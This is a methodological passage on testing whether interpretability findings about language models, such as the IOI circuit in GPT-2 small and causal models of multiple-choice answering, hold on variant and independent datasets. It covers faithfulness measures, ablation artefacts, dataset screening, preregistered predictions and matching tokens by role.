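New templates can expose more, and for IOI the clearest evidence comes from circuits traced one prompt at a time. In *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) generated 3,000 prompts, 100 for each combination of 15 wordings and two name orders. The indirect object comes first in one order ("When Mary and John went to the store, John gave…") and the subject comes first in the other ("When John and Mary went to the store, John gave…"). For every prompt that the model answered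 correctly, they worked backwards from the answer. At each attention head they reached, they identified a small set of signals without which the head would not have attended strongly to the token in question. A signal is a component's output along one particular direction, so the method records what passes between two components as well as that they are connected. The researchers then grouped the prompts by how many signals their circuits shared.

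Franco and colleagues conclude that no single circuit performs IOI in any of the three models they studied. The circuits fall into families, but what defines a family depends on the model. In GPT-2 small, the circuits for prompts with Mary first form one family and those for prompts with John first form the other, and wording has little effect. In Pythia-160M, a network of similar size and design, the circuits group by wording and hardly at all by name order. In Gemma-2 2B, neither property separates them cleanly. A finding that rephrasing the IOI prompts changes nothing in GPT-2 would not carry over to Pythia, so a test on new inputs needs to be repeated on each model the claim covers.

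The difference between families is hard to see from the participating components alone. Name mover head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9, counting from zero) belongs to both of GPT-2's families, but the signals it receives in one family point partly opposite to those it receives in the other. Another language model labelled the signals. Its labels suggest that the head locates the name "Mary" as the second item of a parallel pair when it comes second, and depends on more general cues about repeated structure when it comes first. Franco and colleagues call these labels suggestive, not conclusive.

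It is also hard to predict which changes will matter. Franco and colleagues wrote IOI prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese for a multilingual model. The circuits grouped first by template structure and then by language, although most people would consider translation the bigger change.

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* reports template-dependent circuits for IOI, Greater-Than and subject-verb agreement in both GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. In one case, the researchers took a circuit found on one sentence and patched it in another to encourage plural verbs, but the model moved towards singular verbs. They argue that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable because nobody can go through every possible template. This seems a little too strong. Circuits with different edges may still compute the same thing, and the families in GPT-2 suggest that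 many phrasings can share a circuit. But we can't infer how many families there would be in ordinary text from 30 combinations of wording and order, all chosen by the researchers.

### DoubleIO and TripleIO

A variant can also target a condition that the explanation requires. The three-step algorithm for IOI works only if one of the names occurs just once. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, wrote two kinds of prompt that break this condition. DoubleIO takes the standard prompt, which they call base IOI, and adds "Mary was happy" after the visit to the store, so that John gives the drink in a separate sentence. TripleIO also adds "Mary sat on a bench".

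In DoubleIO both names occur twice, so the algorithm discards both and has nothing to output. In TripleIO Mary is the more frequent name, and a rule that suppressed the most frequent name would answer "John". Nainani and colleagues did not discover the circuit, but they extended its discoverers' prompt format and generated prompts in the same way, so their prompts are variants, not an outside dataset. Wang and colleagues had already tried similar prompts and found that the network did worse on them but, according to Nainani and colleagues, did not run the circuit on them.

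For each type of prompt, Nainani and colleagues generated 200 examples and measured the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" in the full network and in the original 26-head circuit with everything outside the circuit set to average values. Faithfulness here is the circuit's logit difference divided by the network's.

| | Base IOI | DoubleIO | TripleIO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference, full network | 3.484 | 2.118 | 1.227 |
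| Logit difference, original circuit | 3.119 | 2.722 | 3.174 |
| Faithfulness | 0.895 | 1.285 | 2.586 |

GPT-2 small still tends to give the right name. Comparing only the two names, a logit difference of 2.118 corresponds to a probability of about 89 per cent for "Mary", and 1.227 to about 77 per cent. But the extra sentence makes the task harder for the model. Rai and colleagues tested a similar prompt with "Mary was talking on the phone" in the middle and found that the model's accuracy fell from 98.8 to 68.4 per cent. The extra sentence hardly lowers the circuit's performance, which is slightly better on TripleIO than on the prompts its discoverers designed it for.

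A faithfulness of 2.586 on TripleIO should not count as a pass, even though it exceeds a threshold such as 0.8, because faithfulness measures how well the circuit reproduces the network. These prompts are hard for the network, so a circuit that handles them easily must be missing whatever makes them hard, and it gets the right answers by a different method from the network's. A better measure is the distance from 1, which *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* calls unfaithfulness. It rises from 0.105 on the base prompts to 0.285 on DoubleIO and 1.586 on TripleIO.

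In the same study, the researchers warn that the ratio can become enormous when the network's own effect is close to zero. Unfaithfulness reached about 20 on one agreement prompt, and they attribute such extreme values mostly to the small denominator. Some of the rise in TripleIO's score comes from the network's lower logit difference. But the mismatch is real, because the plain gap between circuit and network also grows, from 0.365 on the base prompts to 0.604 and then 1.947.

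### How ablation gave the circuit the answer

Nainani and colleagues traced the mismatch to the ablation. To evaluate the circuit, the experimenter overwrites every path outside it with averages. The original circuit contains only the connections that mattered on the base prompts. The second "John" is the only repeated name in those prompts, so the circuit keeps only that word's path through the duplicate token heads and the induction heads, which do a similar job.

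In a DoubleIO prompt, both "John" and "Mary" are repeated. In the intact network, the second "Mary" produces its own signal, which leads some of the S-inhibition heads to reduce attention to Mary as well as to John. The ablation removes that signal because its path lies outside the circuit. The S-inhibition heads then act only on the repetition of "John", which is always the wrong answer, so the name mover heads copy "Mary". The ablation therefore determines which of the two repeated names the circuit discards. Nainani and colleagues call this artefact S2 hacking, after the label S2 for the second occurrence of the subject.

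They traced the imbalance from head to head, starting with duplicate token head 3.0, which favours neither repeated name in the full network but favours "John" in the circuit. The imbalance then passes through induction heads 5.5 and 5.9 to S-inhibition head 8.6. In the full network, head 8.6 attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary", but in the circuit it attends more than twice as much to "John". Two other S-inhibition heads, 7.3 and 7.9, attend mainly to "John" even in the full network, which may be why GPT-2 still gets most of these prompts right.

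Holding out more base prompts could not have revealed the artefact, because no base prompt contains a second repeated name whose signal the ablation could remove.

Nainani and colleagues then used the original discovery method to search for new circuits on the variants. In both, they found the same 26 heads and no others. The base circuit has 110 edges. The DoubleIO circuit adds 10 that start from the second "Mary", and the TripleIO circuit adds another 10 from the third. The base circuit therefore supplies 91.66 per cent of the edges for DoubleIO and 84.61 per cent for TripleIO. The new circuits have logit differences of 1.621 and 0.974 and faithfulness of 0.765 and 0.778, respectively. They reproduce the network's difficulty with the variants, but their logit differences are more than a fifth below the network's.

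Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. That is fair as a claim about the components, but the circuit as Wang and colleagues specified it did not transfer. Neither did the three-step algorithm, which has no rule for choosing between two repeated names. Complete overlap of heads is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because head 9.9 receives different signals depending on the order of the names. Name order also matters on DoubleIO prompts, where the network's logit difference was 2.829 when Mary came first and 1.199 when John did. Nainani and colleagues suspect that head 2.2, which attends mostly to the name that appeared first, helps to decide between the two, but they leave the full account to later work.

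### Thirty-two variants of four tasks

One circuit and two variants are too few to show how common such failures are. Rai and colleagues built 32 variants of four tasks: seven of IOI, 17 of entity binding, five of addition and three of sequence completion, in which the model continues a repeated series of words. The variants differ in complexity (two or three people, for instance), syntax, or the kind of names and labels they use. They used 600 prompts from each variant to find a circuit containing 5 per cent of the network's edges, then tested that circuit on 200 held-out prompts from a related variant. The models were GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each tested only on tasks it performs reasonably well.

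A foreign circuit rarely matches the local one exactly, so they needed a rule for what counts as failure. Let f(C_i, D_j) be the faithfulness of variant i's circuit on variant j's prompts. The loss from using the foreign circuit is

Δ = f(C_j, D_j) − f(C_i, D_j)

They counted a transfer as failed only if Δ exceeded the variation they found by resampling the two variants' test prompts. This gave 136 pairs of variants, counting each model separately.

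| Task | Transfers both ways | One way | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the pairs transfer in both directions. The total mostly reflects entity binding, which supplies 101 of the 136 pairs, so it shouldn't be read as a general failure rate. Sequence completion transferred every time. The rule accounts for chance in the test prompts but not in the discovery of the circuit. Discovery on another 600 prompts might have given a different circuit, which may explain some of the narrower failures.

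The larger failures are harder to dismiss. In one set of variants, the prompt lists eight objects in eight boxes, and only the position of the queried box changes. In Qwen, the circuit found on questions about the first box had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Circuits also overlapped less the further apart the positions were, with an overlap of 0.60 to 0.76 for neighbouring positions and 0.41 for the first and eighth. This agrees with the finding that models bind entities through a mixture of mechanisms whose weights depend on position.

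Rai and colleagues suggest that when transfer works in only one direction, one mechanism may include the other, or the two may be distinct but overlap. The number of shared edges does little to distinguish these possibilities. The median overlap was 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way and 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways.

If a circuit fails on a variant, adding that variant to the discovery dataset and searching for a circuit that covers everything can mislead, as another experiment by Rai and colleagues shows. They discovered one circuit in Llama on an equal mixture of two largely unrelated tasks, addition and entity binding. Its faithfulness was 0.92 on addition, the same as for a circuit found on addition alone, and 0.70 on entity binding, where the dedicated circuit scored 0.60. Yet the addition circuit scored −0.17 on entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit scored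 0.12 on addition. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28 per cent belonged to both dedicated circuits, 15 per cent only to the addition circuit, 55 per cent only to the entity-binding circuit, and 2 per cent to neither. The method had put two mechanisms into one circuit, and the circuit's faithfulness scores did not reveal this. Researchers should therefore keep variants they intend as a test out of the discovery data.

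Rai and colleagues propose sorting the prompts into groups with similar edge scores before looking for circuits. For the seven pairs that transferred in neither direction, this largely separated the two variants. For the other pairs, the resulting circuits were not consistently more distinct than those from a random split.

### Researchers vary only what they have thought of

All these tests vary properties that somebody thought might matter. Nainani and colleagues saw that the second step of the algorithm needs exactly one repeated name, so they tested prompts that break that requirement. They had not set out to test name order, and they found its large effect only because their prompts happened to include both orders.

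Even 32 variants have much in common. Each of the 17 entity-binding variants lists objects in boxes and then asks about one box. The counterfactual inputs for IOI all replace the repeated subject with a random name (or two names, in prompts with three people). If a circuit depends on that replacement, or on the listing of objects one after another, none of the 136 comparisons would show it. Sorting prompts into groups doesn't help either, since the groups can only contain prompts that have already been written.

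A failure on a variant that changes only one thing is easier to explain than a failure on an outside dataset, which differs in many ways at once. But the variants in these studies seldom change only one thing. DoubleIO repeats Mary's name, and it also adds a clause and puts more words between the opening names and the end of the prompt. Isolating the repetition would require a control prompt with an added clause of the same length that doesn't mention her. In the passive variant of Rai and colleagues, "John gave a drink to" becomes "John was given drink by". They describe the roles of giver and recipient as preserved, but Mary, the answer in both versions, receives the drink in one and gives it in the other. When the queried box moves from first to eighth in a list of eight, it moves away from the start and towards the end by the same amount, so the fall from 0.93 to 0.27 can't show which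 of these distances matters.

Changing one thing at a time also leaves most combinations untested. Suppose ten properties of a prompt can each take two values. The base prompts and ten single-change variants cover only 11 of the 1,024 combinations. A mechanism that breaks only when the text is long and mentions a second candidate would still work on all 11. A dataset written for another purpose may well contain such combinations, even if nobody has listed them. It seems best to use the outside dataset first to find out whether the mechanism breaks, and then targeted variants to find out why.

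## Finding or building an independent dataset for the same behaviour

Few datasets are completely independent of the causal model, because researchers in the same field share examples, word lists and habits. So it is more useful to ask in which respects a dataset is independent, and to what degree.

### Degrees of independence

How independent a dataset is depends on who wrote it, why and how they made it, what sources they used, and whether they knew the causal model. A dataset can be independent in one of these respects and not in the others. Mueller and colleagues, for example, generated new IOI prompts from 43 templates for their benchmark. Anyone who tests the 26-head circuit of Wang and colleagues on these prompts is using other people's data. But Mueller and colleagues knew the circuit well, wrote the prompts for interpretability experiments, and generated them by filling templates,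 some of which overlap with the original ones. The prompts are therefore closer to a variant of the original dataset than to an outside dataset.

A dataset's purpose probably affects its independence more than its authorship does. Two groups that have never met will both choose short sentences and common one-token names if both need token positions to line up. Someone writing questions for a school science exam doesn't need token positions to line up, so they have no such reason to write that way.

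A dataset's sources are easy to overlook because datasets build on one another. The same benchmark's multiple-choice questions about colours extend an earlier interpretability dataset, which drew on one from 2021. Moving between these datasets therefore changes the authors more than the material.

A dataset published before anyone proposed the causal model can't have been adapted to it. But if the discoverers modelled their own prompts on that dataset, the two still share assumptions.

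An interchange intervention also needs pairs of inputs, and few existing datasets supply them. The tester, who knows the causal model, usually has to make the counterfactual inputs. The prompts can therefore be independent when the pairs are not, so it helps to record the two separately. Mueller and colleagues ran into this problem with addition. They built pairs in which the counterfactual sum needed a carry exactly when the original did not. Interventions on Llama-3.1 8B then seemed to locate a carry variable at the last token. However, the carry in those pairs was perfectly correlated with the tens digit of the answer, and the effect disappeared when they drew the counterfactual sums at random. The copied activations had probably held the tens digit. Taking the sums from a textbook would not have helped if the researchers had kept the same pairing rule.

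### Describing the behaviour and searching for it

The search starts with a written description of the behaviour that lets someone who has never seen the discovery prompts decide whether a text fits. For IOI, the description could be that one of two people in a text gives something away, and the model names the other as the recipient. This is better than "the model completes 'When A and B went to the store, B gave a drink to'", which only describes a template. "The model gives the name that occurs once" is worse still, because it assumes the three-step algorithm and excludes the texts that could refute it.

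That wording includes sentences that refer to the giver only as "he", where the algorithm cannot choose between the names because neither is repeated. The discoverers can exclude such cases by requiring that the giver's name has occurred before, but that condition then belongs in the published claim. A description can also be too broad. "The model keeps track of who did what" covers tasks with so little in common that a failure on one of them would be almost no evidence about IOI.

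The second thing to bring to the search is the dataset audit's list of properties that the discovery dataset holds constant. A candidate dataset is useful to the extent that it varies these properties.

Behavioural benchmarks usually differ most in purpose from the original dataset, and they come with answer keys. BigToM is one such benchmark for belief tracking. Their main weaknesses are that they lack matched pairs and that older public ones may have been in the network's training data.

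Linguistic test suites contain controlled sentences with known grammatical properties, but the sentences are short and often follow one pattern. Interpretability datasets from other groups usually contain paired examples with aligned tokens, but they also reflect their builders' design habits.

Natural text offers the most variety but the fewest labels. It can be used for just one prompt of each pair. In a task about cities that Mueller and colleagues took from an earlier benchmark, the original input is a prompt for an attribute of a city, such as its continent, and half of the counterfactual inputs are random Wikipedia sentences that mention a city. If such a sentence mentions Paris, the experimenter knows that the copied variable should be "Europe", even though the sentence contains no question and has no correct continuation.

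### Screening the candidates

A candidate has to pass five checks:

- It shows the same behaviour. Ideally, two people who have not seen the model's answers apply the written description to a sample and compare their decisions.
- It varies at least some of the properties on the audit's list.
- The model answers accurately enough, on the counterfactual inputs as well as the original ones.
- Someone can work out the value of each variable in the causal model for each prompt, from an answer key, annotations or the text itself.
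- The prompts can form pairs on which the causal model and its rivals make different predictions.

The result of the accuracy check depends on how answers are scored. Llama-3.1 8B gave the right name for 71 per cent of Mueller and colleagues' IOI prompts when it had to generate the answer, but for all of them when it had to rank the two names. High accuracy on the original prompts is also not enough, because the model can still fail on the counterfactual ones. If it is right on a share a of the original inputs and a share b of the counterfactual inputs, the share of pairs with two right answers can range from a + b − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) to the smaller of a and b.

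In multiple-choice answering, for example, the model reads a question with labelled options and outputs the label of the right one. Suppose a researcher has a causal model that works on the colour questions. A typical question states that a box is brown, asks what colour it is, and lists four colours as options A to D. The obvious candidate for an independent dataset is the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), a 2018 collection of school science questions with an easy and a challenge part. The table shows Gemma-2 2B's screening results on both parts, using accuracies from Mueller and colleagues. The row on usable pairs is based on the bounds above.

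| | Colour questions (discovery) | ARC Easy | ARC Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same behaviour | yes | yes | yes |
| What varies | object, colour, place of the answer | also subject, wording, length and knowledge needed | as for ARC Easy |
| What stays fixed | four options, question first, "Answer:" last | the same | the same |
| Accuracy, original questions | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| Accuracy, answer moved and new letters | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
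| Usable share of such pairs | 0.74 | 0.34 to 0.55 | 0 to 0.41 |
| Where the variables come from | the generator | the answer key | the answer key |
| Available edits | format and content | format only | format only |

ARC Easy passes, and its public test set of 1,188 questions would leave between about 400 and 650 pairs. ARC Challenge is doubtful for this model but could be used with Llama-3.1 8B, which has accuracies of 0.79 and 0.67. GPT-2 small fails on all of these datasets, scoring 6 per cent on the colour questions and 3 per cent on each part of ARC.

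The pairs Gemma answers most accurately are also the least informative. If the edit only moves the right answer, accuracy on ARC Easy hardly changes (0.78), but copying the answer's position and copying its letter then predict the same output, because the letters are in the same order in both prompts. Replacing A to D with arbitrary letters separates the two predictions but lowers accuracy. When only the letters change, accuracy falls to 0.57 on ARC Easy and 0.70 on the colour questions, so unfamiliar letters seem to be hard for this model whatever the subject.

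Neither part of ARC varies the number of options. Testing different numbers would require a variant like the colour questions Mueller and colleagues also made, which have two to ten options.

### One causal model on colour questions and science questions

Mueller and colleagues tested one causal model on both the colour questions and ARC Easy. One variable holds the position of the right option, from 1 to 4, and the other holds the answer letter, which the network looks up from the position. If the right option is third in the counterfactual input, copying the position variable into the run on the original input should produce the letter of the original's third option. Copying the answer variable should produce the counterfactual's answer letter, regardless of that letter's position.

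With subspaces fitted by DAS, IIA for the position variable at the best layer was 93 per cent on the colour questions and 88 per cent on ARC Easy in Gemma-2 2B, and 91 and 84 per cent in Llama-3.1 8B. Averaged over all layers, the scores differed by only one to three points between the datasets. These figures combine pairs that change the position, the letters or both. A pair that changes only the letters leaves the position as it was, so if each type has equal weight, an intervention with no effect would score about a third, far below the observed scores. The answer variable scored 94 per cent or more at the best layer on both datasets, but this is weak evidence, because copying the whole vector has to succeed at the last token of the last layer, where the network is about to output the letter.

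The causal model therefore transfers well, but for two reasons this is an easier test than the change from boxes to biology suggests. First, the causal model doesn't describe how the network works out which option is right. It treats that step as a lookup table, and that is where reading a colour off the prompt differs most from recalling a scientific fact. Second, the steps it does describe operate on a list of four lettered options, which looks much the same in both datasets.

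They also fitted a separate subspace on each dataset, with about 300 training examples for the colour questions and 9,000 for ARC Easy. The result supports the claim that both kinds of question involve a position variable, but it doesn't show that the same subspace carries it in both. Testing that would require applying the subspace fitted on the colour questions to ARC Easy without refitting it.

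### Borrowing IOI templates and a list of heads

Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, carried subspaces over to other datasets unchanged. He wrote 165 sentence frames for IOI and used them to extract two subspaces in each of six language models, one at the repeated name and one at the final token. He also used these frames to set the subspaces' sizes, 16 to 143 dimensions in total. He then tested the subspaces on 27 more frames of his own, with 40 new names, and on the 15 templates of Wang and colleagues.

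The score, AUC, is 1 when the model's preference between the two names always distinguishes prompts with one answer from prompts with the other. It is 0.5 at chance and 0 when the preference is always reversed. When Schiffman kept only the two subspaces and set the rest of the activations at those places to their averages, the score stayed at 1.00 on the borrowed templates in all six models. Reversing the activations within either subspace brought it below 0.08. If the network depends on the subspaces, removing both should bring the score close to 0.5, but the results of this test were more mixed.

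| AUC after removing both subspaces | Extraction frames | Schiffman's held-out frames | Templates of Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| LLaMA-3.1 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Gemma-2 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.60 |

The first column is at or below 0.55 by design, because Schiffman chose the subspace sizes to meet that cutoff. On the borrowed templates, only the three GPT-2 models still meet it. In the larger models, something outside the subspaces evidently helps to find the name. But in five of the six models, results were closer to chance on the borrowed templates than on his own held-out frames, so the borrowed templates were mostly the easier test. Perhaps 15 templates that one group wrote for one experiment vary less than his frames. Independence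 protects against prompts tailored to the mechanism but doesn't guarantee variety, so screening has to check for both.

The two sets of prompts are also related. Wang and colleagues could not have known about Schiffman's subspaces, but he took the task from them, and both his frames and their templates repeat one of the two names. Tests on the borrowed templates therefore can't show what happens without that repetition.

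A researcher can also borrow the list of components to test. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, study why other parts of a network seem to compensate when one part is disabled. They argue that these other parts were already opposing the disabled part before it was disabled, and that their contribution changes linearly as its signal weakens. They developed this account on true-or-false statements in four models, where 68 of the 81 directions they tested had a slope reliably different from zero. Because they had selected those directions themselves, they repeated the test on the IOI task in GPT-2 small, using heads published by Wang and colleagues and one head from a later study.

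The published list of heads gave Ahmad and colleagues a clear prediction to test. They altered two name mover heads in layer 9, which can affect the ten listed heads in later layers but not the ten in layer 8 or earlier. Seven of the ten later heads followed the straight-line rule, and none of the earlier ones did. This contrast depends somewhat on the one measurement of the unaltered network. When they refitted the lines without it, one earlier head followed the rule and two later heads no longer did.

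Their example is useful because it removes a choice that testers normally make, although the researchers still decided which heads to alter. But it applies a general rule to a new behaviour, so it doesn't test whether their findings on true-or-false statements would hold on a different set of such statements.

### Writing, mining or generating new prompts

If no existing dataset passes the screening, somebody has to build one. The simplest way is to give a second author only the written description of the behaviour and ask them to write whole texts rather than fill slots in a template. This author should not see the discovery prompts, the causal model or the audit's list.

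The old assumptions can return through the description given to the second author, especially if it includes an example, because people imitate examples closely. They can also return through the second author's training, since anyone who has read about IOI is likely to begin with two people going to a store. Someone from outside the field is therefore preferable. The discoverers can also reintroduce the assumptions by rejecting texts that look awkward for their method, such as those with names that span several tokens. It is better to let the second author decide which texts fit the description, and to count the texts that the experiment cannot use.

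Sentences can be mined from a corpus instead of written for the test, but the search query can introduce the same assumptions. A search for two names, one of them repeated, followed by "gave" and "to" retrieves natural sentences that fit the IOI template. A broader query, such as any verb of giving within a few sentences of two names, returns many irrelevant passages that people then have to sort by hand. The experiment also needs passages that end in a name, whereas most writers would use a pronoun and put "gave her a drink". Passages that do end in a name may be unusual in other ways, for instance because a pronoun would have been ambiguous. The network may also have seen the passage in training, in which case changing the names helps to distinguish use of the context from recall.

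A language model can write many prompts, but how they vary depends on the request. Mueller and colleagues had ChatGPT produce many of the names, places and objects for their IOI data, then checked them by hand. This only puts new words into fixed templates. Asking for whole passages that fit the description produces more variation, but the model has probably read the published IOI examples and may reproduce their pattern, particularly if the request includes one. If the network under test or a closely related model writes the prompts, they may also contain more of the phrasings that the network handles well. Using a model from another family and tabulating the results for the audited properties should catch the more obvious repetition.

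### What SyntaxGym lost and gained in CausalGym

Researchers can convert an existing behavioural dataset into one that supports interventions instead of writing new sentences. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) did this with SyntaxGym, a collection of 33 suites of English sentences for testing language models on grammar. Each suite covers one grammatical feature and has fewer than 50 items. Each item contains several versions of a sentence, some grammatical and some not, and tests whether the model assigns higher probability to the right words than to the wrong ones.

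One suite tests whether the verb agrees with its subject when another noun stands between them. An item might include "The author near the senators is good" and the same sentence with "are". This pair works for a behavioural test but not for an intervention, because the text before the verb is identical in both sentences, so the two runs have no difference to copy. Arora and colleagues therefore did not use BLiMP, a much larger collection of grammatical contrasts. They needed two grammatical sentences that differ in one feature, and SyntaxGym's format made these easy to construct.

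SyntaxGym's own grammatical versions would not quite have worked either, because the second one in this item, "The authors near the senator are good", changes the number of both nouns. A researcher who intervened with that pair could not tell whether the copied activations carried the number of the subject or of the other noun. Arora and colleagues kept the other noun constant and contrasted "The author near the senators" with "The authors near the senators". This isolates the subject's number and adds a combination of two plural nouns, which the original item's grammatical versions lacked.

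To get enough examples, CausalGym treated the matching parts of the items as slots and recombined them, removing by hand the options that would have produced doubtful sentences. This provided 400 training examples and 100 evaluation examples per task. CausalGym has 29 tasks, 28 of them from SyntaxGym. It dropped two suites on centre-embedded clauses because they did not yield grammatical pairs.

The recombination adds sentences without adding much variety. If a suite had 20 items and three free slots, it could yield 8,000 prompts, but all of them would use the same 20 subjects and the same order of parts. The separately written items become a template, and the training and evaluation examples come from the same slots. The behaviour also becomes narrower, because SyntaxGym can compare probabilities at any part of a sentence, while each CausalGym task only contrasts two kinds of next word.

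Whether it is worth giving up the original items to get more examples depends on the experiment. Arora and colleagues needed hundreds of examples mainly because they were fitting directions to each task. Someone who brings a fixed subspace from a discovery dataset doesn't need to fit anything, so they could keep the 40 or so original items and edit each just enough to make a pair. The estimate would be less precise, but each item would remain a separate piece of evidence.

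CausalGym includes a useful control for anyone who refits on outside data. Arora and colleagues replaced the expected next words with arbitrary ones, so that a task about "he" and "she" became one about "dog" and "give", and fitted directions again. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, DAS shifted the log odds towards the counterfactual answer by an average of 9.95 on the real tasks, only 2.48 more than on the arbitrary ones. Directions taken from a simple linear classifier shifted the log odds by 3.42 on the real tasks, 3.79 more than on the arbitrary ones. Much of DAS's success therefore came from its ability to produce whatever output it was trained to produce, so a high score after refitting on ARC or any other outside dataset needs the same comparison.

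### Fixing the rules and predictions first

Each step so far leaves room for judgement, and judgement after the fact tends to favour the mechanism. A natural sentence on which the intervention fails can nearly always be called an odd example of the behaviour. The researchers should therefore write down the following before they run any intervention on the outside data:

- the description of the behaviour, the rules for including a text, and the version of the dataset;
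- how they will score accuracy and which prompts they will discard;
- the rule for forming pairs;
- the causal model and the alignment, including the layer, the way to find the token position, and the size of any subspace;
- the output that the causal model and each rival predict for every pair, and the result that would count as a failure.

At this stage, the researchers also need to decide how to treat prompts for which the causal model has no output, such as an IOI sentence without a repeated name. They can exclude these prompts and narrow the claim, or include them and count them as failures.

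Measuring the unaltered network's accuracy is harmless because it reveals nothing about the interventions. A small pilot to check that the code finds the right tokens is also harmless, as long as its prompts stay out of the final test.

The two studies that borrowed IOI material show how much such choices can matter. In the true-or-false experiments, Ahmad and colleagues fixed their list of directions before altering anything and did not revise it. In the IOI experiment, they report that seven of the ten later heads passed, but that all ten pass under the convention for reference values they had used for the true-or-false statements. Reporting both results is good practice, but readers could know which one was the test only if the convention had been chosen in advance.

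Schiffman set the sizes of his subspaces before turning to the borrowed templates. He also tried other sizes on those templates. With 48 dimensions at each place instead of 32 and 35, the removal score for LLaMA-3.1 fell from 0.63 to 0.51, which suggests that the original subspaces were slightly too small. But if he adopted the larger size on this evidence, he would need another outside dataset to test it, because the 15 templates would have helped to choose the subspace.

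## Running the interventions on outside data and scoring them

Once the rules and predictions are on record, the experiment has six steps:

1. Run the unaltered network on every original and counterfactual input and confirm that it shows the behaviour.
2. Label each input with the value of every variable in the causal model and its rivals.
3. Form pairs on which these models predict different outputs.
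4. In both inputs, find the tokens that play the role named in the alignment.
5. Copy the activations and record what the network generates.
6. Compare the output with each prediction.

Suppose the hypothesis is the positional model of retrieval and the outside dataset consists of short restaurant scenes. One reads: "Rosalind ordered the soup. Her nephew Ben, who was late, took the coffee, Dr Okafor chose the fish and Lena the salad. Who had the coffee?" For the counterfactual input, the tester keeps the scene but rearranges the names and dishes. Lena now orders the fish in the first sentence, and the question becomes "Who had the fish?"

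| Causal model | Value in the original | Value copied in | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positional | 2 | 1 | Rosalind |
| Lexical | coffee | fish | Dr Okafor |
| Reflexive | Ben | Lena | Lena |

An intervention with no effect would leave the answer as Ben, so every outcome has its own name.

Labelling free text requires decisions that templated text does not. If a scene opens with a waiter who orders nothing, the tester has to decide whether he counts as the first item, because counting him shifts every positional prediction by one. The tester should fix this rule in advance, along with the others. Scoring names of several tokens also needs care, because if only the first token is compared, any name starting with "Dr" would count as correct when the answer is "Dr Okafor".

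The results should include the share of outputs that match each causal model, the share that did not change, and the share that match nothing. IIA alone can't show whether an intervention had no effect or produced the output that a rival causal model predicts. The unmatched outputs are also worth examining because they can suggest a better causal model, as they did for Gur-Arieh and colleagues.

### Matching tokens by role

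If an alignment uses the tenth token, the tester first has to restate that position as a role, such as "the second mention of the giver". When a role covers several tokens, the simplest choice is the last one, because it is the only one that can carry information about the whole phrase.

*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) does this systematically for circuits. Its dataset schema is an ordered list of labelled spans that together cover the whole prompt. In Greater-Than prompts, for example, the subject span can hold "war" or "Black Plague", which takes more tokens. The method scores each connection at each token, adds up the scores within a span and averages the totals over the prompts. The resulting circuit consists of connections between spans, which the method converts back into connections between tokens to test the circuit on a particular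 prompt.

A common alternative is to add up each edge's scores over all positions, but positive and negative effects can then cancel. For IOI in GPT-2 small, this cancellation changed 17.1 per cent of the top 1 per cent of edges, whereas a different sample of prompts changed only 3.9 per cent.

Haklay and colleagues tested schemas on IOI, Greater-Than and Winobias, a set of sentences for testing gender bias in how models interpret pronouns. They used 500 prompts to find each circuit and another 500 to evaluate it. Their main score, hard faithfulness, is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full network produce the same next token. Circuits found with schemas reached high scores with far fewer edges than circuits that ignored position. Hard faithfulness is convenient for outside data because it doesn't require a particular wrong answer to compare with the right one.

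They also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write the schemas and apply them. In the best of three runs for each setting, between 92 and 100 per cent of prompts received a valid division into spans, and a human annotator agreed with 82 to 100 per cent of the labels. In the worst run, only 48 per cent of prompts received a valid division. The circuits were about as faithful as those based on human schemas, provided that Claude was also given the tokens that most affected the target network's answer. If a tester uses this information, the network's behaviour on outside prompts influences the alignment, so those prompts should stay out of the final test.

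Schemas have not yet been rigorously tested on free text, because all three datasets came from templates. Schemas also require the spans to appear in the same order in every prompt, so Haklay and colleagues had to treat IOI prompts with Mary first and those with John first as separate datasets. An interchange intervention does not need a full schema, because only the roles named in the alignment have to occur in both prompts.

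### What to freeze

What a success on outside data supports depends on how much the tester refitted.

| Claim | Kept from the discovery dataset | Refitted on outside data |
|---|---|---|
| The causal model describes the behaviour here too | the variables and their rules | layer, token role, subspace |
| Its variables are in the same places | the above, plus layer, token role and subspace size | the directions of the subspace |
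| The same subspace carries the variable | everything | nothing |

The claims become stronger from top to bottom. Mueller and colleagues allowed a new subspace and layer for each dataset when they tested on the colour questions and ARC Easy, so their test supports only the weakest claim. Schiffman's test on borrowed IOI templates addressed the strongest claim. A causal model can hold on two datasets even when the fitted subspaces differ, as they did between CausalToM and BigToM.

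The same distinctions apply to circuits. One can search for a new circuit on the outside data, keep the components and search only for new connections, or keep every connection. Nainani and colleagues used the second approach for their DoubleIO result.

Another option is to translate between two subspaces. *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026) fitted a subspace in each of two domains, learned a mapping between the subspaces' coordinates from 70 per cent of the data, and evaluated it on the remaining 30 per cent. Success would suggest that both domains arrange the information similarly, even if the directions differ.

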